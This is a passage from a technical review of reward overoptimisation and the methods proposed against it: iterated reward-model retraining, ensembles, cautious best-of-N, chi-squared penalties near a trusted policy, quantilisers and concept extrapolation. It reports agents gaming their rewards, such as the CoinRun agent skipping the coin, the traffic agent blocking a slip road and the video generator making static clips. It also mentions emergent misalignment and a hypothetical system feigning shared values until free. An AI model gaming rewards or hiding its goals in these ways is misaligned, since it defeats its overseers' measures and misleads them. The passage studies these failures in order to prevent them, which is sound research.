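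The test on unseen training histories is more informative. The KL divergence between observed and predicted choices averaged 0.153, close to the 0.151 on the fitted data and much better than the 0.368 from assigning equal probabilities. A version that used only the last stage of training got 0.207, so the earlier stage mattered. A version given both stages but not their order got 0.155, so order made little difference overall.

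These results come from one toy environment and one type of network, with a single training run for each history. Predicting what a commercial language model will pursue is much harder, partly because nobody can list its possible goals the way one can list combinations of four colours and six shapes. But language models also go through several stages of training, and Brown and Young cite recent cases in which further training had unexpected and often worrying effects. Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues reported that common remedies can hide the problem until something in the context triggers it.

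If rewarding an exploit can have the same effect, a predictor's errors could cause damage well beyond the inputs it misjudges. Measuring only the true score on the training task wouldn't reveal this.

### Is reward the optimisation target?

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that people often assume, without good reason, that a trained agent will seek reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if, given the choice, it reliably takes the reward without completing the task rather than completing the task without the reward. A reward optimiser trained with rewards for eating pizza would take the reward and leave the pizza. Turner expects that deep reinforcement learning will not usually produce such agents, because a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those may concern pizza rather than reward.

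The CoinRun results fit this argument, since an agent that runs past the coin does not maximise reward. But Turner specified in a note added in 2023 that the argument applies only to methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, without planning ahead using a model of the world.

The writer Gwern Branwen objected that reward is the target for many reinforcement-learning algorithms. This dispute prompted the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Critics of Turner's essay point to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches through possible moves and compares them using a learned estimate of who will win. AlphaZero still uses this estimate when it plays, so it will choose a move that the estimate overrates if its search finds one.

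Another forum essay, *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics*, distinguishes learning what to pursue from choosing actions to achieve it. An agent whose training has stopped does only the second, while people do both at once. Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what kind of agent is under discussion:

| Agent | When predicted scores affect its behaviour | Response to a flaw that training never reached |
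|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Whenever it chooses an output | Selects the flawed output if it is among the draws and scores highest |
| Planner that scores plans with the predictor | Whenever it makes a plan | Exploits the flaw if planning finds it |
| Policy that has finished training | Only during training | Exploits the flaw by accident, or if it has learned to seek high scores |
| Policy that is still training | Whenever training updates it | May come across the flaw and then repeat it |

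Researchers still disagree about how often a trained policy has learned to seek high scores. Some critics think that language models do, and that this is why they exploit errors in their rewards. But the exploits alone don't show this, because a habit that training rewarded would look the same. One could test for the difference by telling the agent that the predictor no longer rewards a familiar exploit and observing what it does without further training. An agent that sought high scores would drop the exploit, while one acting from habit might continue.

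Turner's argument doesn't rule out reward optimisers either. If training covers enough different tasks, "go right" and any other simple substitute will fail on most of them. "Work out what the predictor rewards and do that" would succeed on all of them, so training would reinforce it if the agent ever tried it. A CoinRun agent can't form such a plan, but a language model might if it has been given text about its own training methods.

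### Learned faces and the most face-like image

Even an agent that pursues what its predictor learned might be safe if the predictor learned the right thing closely enough. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, defends this possibility by comparing human values to faces. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile because leaving out a single one, such as the dislike of boredom, could lead to a future that repeats the same perfect moment for ever. Grace replies that faces could also be called fragile, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, just as someone listing human values from memory might forget the dislike of boredom.

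Learned values would probably have small errors rather than missing parts, and Grace couldn't think of a small error that would be catastrophic. People's values also differ, so an AI system's values might only need to be about as close to yours as another person's are. She makes an exception for a system that learns some unrelated goal and pretends to share its designers' values until it is free to act.

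Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was not persuaded, and replied on Twitter that he would take notice once the supposedly most face-like image looked human. He accepted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but said that they produce something not very human when asked for the most face-like thing possible.

Others objected that "most face-like" is ambiguous. It could mean the picture an image generator produces when all its random input numbers are set to the middle of their range, which is an ordinary face. Soares apparently meant the image that a face classifier scores highest. His critics pointed out that nobody makes pictures of faces that way, because generators produce typical examples instead of searching for a maximum. His defenders answered that an agent told to write an excellent essay has to do more than produce a typical one, so it matters which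 essay would score highest on its measure of quality.

Soares was largely right about what ordinary classifiers rate highest, as the search for images that AlexNet would call a starfish had shown. Adversarially trained classifiers give their highest ratings to more recognisable pictures, though that is still a fairly low standard. Grace is right that a learned model can represent typical faces without leaving out anything important. But a generator can do that even if a classifier gives its highest score to a meaningless pattern, because the generator isn't trained to produce that pattern.

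However, the faces Grace used as evidence came from a website whose generator was trained to get high scores from a predictor. The generator was part of a generative adversarial network, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real photographs, and the generator learns to make images that the discriminator scores as real.

This worked because the discriminator kept learning too. Whenever the generator produced a strange image that the discriminator classified as real, that image became a new training example labelled "fake". One participant in the dispute predicted that the faces would become strange if engineers froze the discriminator and kept training the generator, but hadn't tried it. Labelling was also automatic, since every image from the generator was fake. It is much harder to label plans as good or bad for people, especially if the plans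 are more sophisticated than the people judging them.

### Doing better than the examples

Sampling is a good way to avoid a predictor's worst errors, but a generator that imitates human essays will mostly write essays of ordinary human quality. Engineers can improve on this with Sriraman and Block's rule of choosing at random from a top fraction of the outputs. Consider again the predictor that scores 99% of outputs correctly and gives its highest score to the worthless 1%:

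| Fraction of outputs kept | Share of those that are worthless | Average predicted score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Top 10% | 10% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Top 5% | 20% | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Top 2% | 50% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Top 1% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

Mild selection raises the true score from 0.45 to 0.77, even though the outputs the predictor rates highest are all worthless. Stricter selection eliminates the whole gain. An agent can therefore do better than its typical example with a predictor that fails Soares's test, but the stricter the selection, the more reliable the predictor must be at the top of its range.

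Some image generators use a classifier to steer each picture as it forms, which involves a similar trade-off. Stronger steering raises the classifier's score but makes the pictures less realistic. One of Soares's defenders predicted that it would be hard to produce a normal face this way if the generator had trained on every kind of image except faces. For an agent, the equivalent would be a plan unlike anything people have tried. The agent would have no typical examples for its generator to imitate and no labelled ones for its predictor to learn from.

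How much this limits an agent depends on the task. The successful GB1 designs mostly combined familiar mutations, so doing better doesn't always require going far from known examples. A cure assembled from known kinds of molecule might not require it either. A new form of government probably would, and then both the generator and the predictor would have to be right about something absent from their training data.

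Soares also questioned whether anyone could aim an AI system at a human concept, even one it had learned well. The face comparison doesn't address this doubt, because an image generator has no goal separate from the images it produces. Even with a perfectly accurate reward, the CoinRun agents did not learn to pursue the coin until a few training levels put it somewhere else.

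## Ways to keep the predictor accurate where the agent goes

When an agent's outputs stop resembling the predictor's training examples, the obvious remedy is to label some of the new outputs and train the predictor on them. OpenAI and other language model developers have done this in rounds. In each round, they collect answers from the current policy, have people compare them, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again.

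### Retraining in rounds

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes an estimate of how much this should help. It starts from the formula for reinforcement learning, in which the true score is d·(α − β·log d) and d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal steps, with a retrained reward model for each. Every step then adds (d/k)·(α − β·log(d/k)), and the k steps together give

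true score = d·(α − β·log d) + β·d·log k

The last term is the gain from retraining. With α = 1 and β = 1/2, the true score in a single round peaks at 1.4, when d is 2.7. Four rounds over the same distance would give 3.2. The policy could also go further, because each round can repeat the whole gain of the first. The peak after four rounds would be four times as high and at four times the d, which is about 118 nats instead of 7.

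This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The gain would then grow without limit in proportion to the number of rounds, which is hard to believe. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, because it probably doesn't hold for very short steps. Retraining also leaves α unchanged, so it doesn't remove the ordinary optimiser's curse, which they think lowers α.

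*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. Each round added comparisons of answers to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the true score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy reached about 200 nats, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth.

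Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Some of that advantage probably came from having more data, but reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also avoided the collapse. Fresh comparisons therefore help even when the amount of training data doesn't increase.

The starting point of each round also mattered. Resetting the policy to its original version and optimising it again with the new reward model worked most reliably. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and their average true score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes that the policy continues from the previous round but moves only a short way in each one. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, so their results don't directly test the formula. They do suggest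 that engineers shouldn't count on a better reward model to repair a policy that has already overoptimised.

Labelling new outputs in every round is expensive, so some researchers adapt the existing data instead. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to comparisons of answers that the current policy is likely to write. It retrains the reward model in stages, because retraining after every policy update would take too much computing. The weights are ratios of probabilities, as in the protein designers' correction, so n comparisons are again worth roughly n/C. If the policy writes answers unlike any in the data, there are no relevant comparisons to give more weight to. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the reward model to the current policy's answers, and reports faster training and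 better results on a separate test set.

### Retraining during training

When a program can check answers, new labels take very little effort to produce. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses this to update a reward model for maths problems at every training step. The policy writes several solutions, and the reward model scores them using the reference answer. A rule-based checker then picks a solution with the right answer, another language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model learns to score the original above the rewritten version.

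In a separate test, the checker accepted only 63% of correct solutions. It usually rejected the others because it couldn't find an answer in an unusual format. But 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, which makes it a good source of positive examples. With a frozen reward model, the policy's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, whereas with the updated one it reached 58.05%. Updating the reward model prevented this drop but hardly improved on the earlier peak. The method also can't be used without reference answers.

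*CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. The reward model scores the generator's unfinished internal representation of a video, which takes less compute than producing every frame but is easy to exploit. When the reward model was frozen, the generator learned to make nearly static videos. Over 1,000 steps, the predicted score rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while an automatic measure of motion fell from 68 to 28.

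Su and colleagues then updated the reward model on the generator's latest videos. This alone didn't prevent a collapse:

| Training method | Step | Motion | Average of six quality measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68 | 81.4 |
| Updated reward model, no anchor | 350 | 84 | 82.0 |
| Updated reward model, no anchor | 400 | 71 | 81.0 |
| Updated reward model, no anchor | 450 | 17 | 71.9 |
| CoRe | 600 | 87 | 84.1 |

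A lower learning rate only delayed the collapse. CoRe, the full method, also stops rewarding the generator for a higher score once its video scores as well as a real one made for the same prompt. An anchor term keeps the generator's internal features close to those of the real video. CoRe updates the reward model ten times for each generator update. The reward model learns to rank good real videos above both generated videos and poor real ones, so looking real isn't enough for a high score.

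Because of these limits, training does not push the generator to surpass the real videos. All of the improvement in the average came from motion, and the average of the other five measures fell by about half a point.

Both methods use labels from outside the system, either reference answers or real videos. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives a reason to keep such labels. In the work it reviews, models that generated their own reward signals often failed to become reliable judges without human preference data. The survey also warns that training a policy and a reward model together can lead to exploitation that is harder to detect.

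### Several predictors instead of one

Engineers can also train several predictors and distrust outputs they disagree on. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues proposed doing this with reward models, for example by using the lowest score any of them gives. In the earlier tests on engineering designs, maximising the lowest of five predictions roughly doubled the true score on drug-like molecules.

How much it helps to use the lower of two predictors' scores depends on whether the predictors make the same mistakes. Suppose each gives a top score to a worthless 1% of outputs and scores everything else correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both overrate only 0.01% of outputs. Best-of-256 with the lower score then picks a worthless output 2.5% of the time, compared with 92% for one predictor. But if half of each predictor's mistakes are shared, both overrate 0.5% of outputs, and best-of-256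 picks a worthless one 72% of the time. Adding more predictors with the same shared mistakes would not reduce that rate.

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models in an ensemble share errors. In the words of their paper's title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from successive rounds, which had learned from different answers. Averaging their scores gave no significant improvement over using only the latest reward model. Larger reward models, with 160 million parameters, benefited more from averaging and from taking the lowest score. By the fourth round, both methods gave results close to those from pooling all the data. Every model in an ensemble also has to score every output, so the computation needed grows with the ensemble's size.

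### A more cautious best-of-N

Huang and colleagues' more cautious alternative to best-of-N uses a single predictor. It separates the number of draws from the strength of selection, which best-of-N controls with the same setting. If an output has predicted score s, its new probability is

reference probability × max(0, s − λ) / β

Engineers choose β, which sets how cautious the method is. The algorithm draws N outputs and uses their scores to estimate λ, the threshold at which the new probabilities add up to one. It then goes through the draws, rejecting any that score below λ and accepting each of the others with a probability proportional to s − λ, where s is the output's score.

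This rule maximises the average predicted score minus β·(C − 1)/2, where C is the coverage coefficient from the earlier bound on the agent's error. The penalty therefore rises as that bound gets looser. Ignoring constant factors, Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough draws,

shortfall ≤ √(C*·e²) + β·C* + e²/β

Choosing β = e/√C* makes the three terms equal, and the result matches the lower limit for every selection method. Extra draws don't weaken the guarantee. But engineers rarely know e or C*, so they have to find β by experiment.

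The familiar predictor that overrates a worthless 1% of outputs shows what this achieves. With an unlimited number of draws, the formula gives these results:

| β | Share of chosen outputs that are worthless | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.72 |
| 0.03 | 11% | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 22% | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

Best-of-N also reached 0.74, with ten draws, but fell to 0.07 with 256. The cautious rule stays at 0.74 however many draws it uses, provided that β is about right. If β is too small, the rule fails in the same way as best-of-N does when N is too large.

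Experiments with real reward models gave a similar result. Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with the cautious rule on up to 8,192 draws, using the language model Phi-3-Mini, four reward models and three sets of questions. On primary-school maths with the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting level, while the cautious rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised it slightly more, by 13.1% against 12.4%. The cautious rule had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the cautious rule by using the best β for each case but a fixed N for best-of-N.

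Every question in these tests had a right or wrong answer, and the theory predicts that a well-chosen N will already be nearly as good as anything else on such questions. The method might do better on tasks such as judging whole proofs, which Huang and colleagues left for later work.

### Staying near a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, analyse a similar penalty for agents that take many steps. Their starting point is a trusted policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which predicted and true scores have a correlation of r. They prove that any other policy satisfies

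true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ predicted gain − √((1 − r²)·(C − 1)) ]

Both gains are improvements over the trusted policy, measured in standard deviations of the scores under that policy. C is now based on how often the two policies visit each pair of situation and action, and C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence.

The proof uses the fact that, in standard units, the predicted score equals r times the true score plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true score and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²)·(C − 1)). Any predicted gain beyond that must come from a higher true score. For example, if r = 0.8 and C = 5, the remainder can contribute at most 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A predicted gain of 1.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.75, but one of 1.2 or less doesn't guarantee any true gain.

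So engineers can subtract a multiple of √(C − 1) from the agent's reward, with a smaller multiple when the correlation is stronger. Unlike the usual KL penalty on actions, this penalty compares the situations that the policies reach as well as the actions they choose. In a blood-glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin at each step was a small change in actions but eventually moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The chi-squared divergence also grows much faster than the KL divergence when an output becomes far more likely than before. The policy that exploited heavy-tailed scores once in 100,000 times had a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

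Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulator, the agent's reward was average speed. Without a penalty, its cars blocked a slip road to keep the motorway flowing freely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
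|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Blood glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Without a penalty, the agent always ended up worse than the trusted policy. With the chi-squared penalty, it did better than the trusted policy in every environment. It achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulators, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. A penalty for leaving the trusted policy severely limits improvement when much better policies are very different from it.

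The evidence is less direct for learned predictors. Only the chatbot experiment used one, and there the two penalties differed by less than the variation between runs. A chatbot's answer counts as a single action, so penalising visits is the same as penalising actions. Laidlaw and colleagues also reported the best penalty strength for each method, and finding it requires knowing the true reward. The chatbot's "true" reward was a larger reward model, and they didn't train on it because they found that the policy could exploit it too.

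Visit frequencies are difficult to calculate, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained another network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the trusted policy's and estimated C from its output. The penalty therefore depends on a second predictor, which has to keep learning as the agent changes.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) argues more generally that keeping an agent near a trusted policy often prevents the best performance. It proposes instead looking for signs of exploitation in individual steps of the agent's experience. The method worked in several small grid worlds and with simulated robots, but it needs initial data that contain no exploitation.

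### Quantilisers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit the damage from optimisation without knowing anything about the predictor's errors. Her quantiliser starts with a base policy that is safe enough to use, such as an imitation of human behaviour. It ranks the options by predicted score, keeps the top options that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their probability under the base policy. Sriraman and Block's rule for best-of-N applies the same idea to a finite set of draws.

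Every option that remains is 1/q times as likely as before, and the others have probability zero. If harm is never negative, it follows that

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × the base policy's expected harm

Suppose q = 0.01 and the base policy does something disastrous once in 100,000 decisions. The quantiliser then does so at most once in 1,000. This limit holds even if the predictor gives its highest scores to all the disastrous options, in which case the rate is exactly once in 1,000.

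The quantiliser can still improve results a lot. If predicted scores are normally distributed, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-100 also makes no option more than 100 times as likely, so it has the same limit on harm, but its choices average only 2.51. No policy within this 100-fold limit can have a higher average predicted score than the quantiliser.

The guarantee is useful only if harmful options are much rarer than q. In the example with 1% worthless outputs, q = 0.01 allows a failure rate of 100%. Engineers must also show that the base policy is safe enough. A base policy that makes a thousand test decisions without a disaster could still have a disaster rate of 0.3%, so the quantiliser's rate could be as high as 30%. Engineers would need about 30,000 harmless decisions to lower that limit to 1%.

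Quantilising is harder for long plans. If a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, a quantiliser that samples from the top 1% of options at each choice can make the disaster 100³, or a million, times as likely. Applying the quantiliser to complete plans keeps the factor at 100, but the base policy must then produce complete plans worth choosing between. If only one in a billion of its plans would cure a disease, hardly any of the top 1% will do so, even with a perfect predictor.

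### Asking which concept was meant

Sometimes the training data fit two different concepts, and the agent reaches a setting in which the difference matters. Stuart Armstrong and his collaborators propose an approach called concept extrapolation, in which the system detects this, works out the possible meanings, and either asks people which one they intended or acts in a way that is acceptable under several.

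*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) to the game in which agents had learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. After the usual training, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin in other places, without receiving any reward. ACE compared images from these levels with those from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one that gave a high score for reaching the right-hand end and one that gave a high score for reaching the coin.

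In one version, the agent maximised the average of the two candidates. In the other, a person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the image that showed the intended goal, which supplied one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps with the chosen candidate as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested the trained agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

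| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random movements to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, one human choice | 71.7% |

The standard agent beat random rightward movement by 3.6 percentage points, and ACE with a human choice beat it by 16.2. The agents' behaviour in at least one level is better evidence of a changed goal than the percentages are: the ACE agent jumped over the coin and then went back for it, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

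ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't give a result for an agent trained with the true reward on these levels, so some of the misses may reflect a lack of skill. The algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily check the result, and the paper covers a single game with two obvious candidates. Langosco and colleagues had already made the failure much rarer by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels, but their method works only if someone foresees the ambiguity, whereas ACE found it from unlabelled images.

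DivDis, a related method, trains one network with several outputs that agree on the labelled data but are encouraged to differ on unlabelled data. An ordinary ensemble may never reveal an ambiguity in the labelled data, because all its members can learn the same shortcut. Encouraging disagreement makes it more likely that one of the outputs matches what people meant.

Averaging the candidates is safe only if their goals are compatible. An agent can collect a coin and then run right, but it may not be able to make people happy and also cover everything in tiny smiley faces. If one candidate allows much higher scores than the other, maximising their average may amount to maximising that candidate alone. In such cases, it is better for the agent to ask which candidate is right than to average them.

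Asking people a question helps only if the right concept is among the candidates and they can recognise it from what they see. A person could easily choose between a molecular smiley and a happy human. It would be much harder to choose between two economic plans whose effects differ only after twenty years, and pictures of the outcomes might not show the difference. The system also needs examples of the new setting before it acts there. ACE could explore fifty levels of a game without harm, but some real situations can't be explored safely first.
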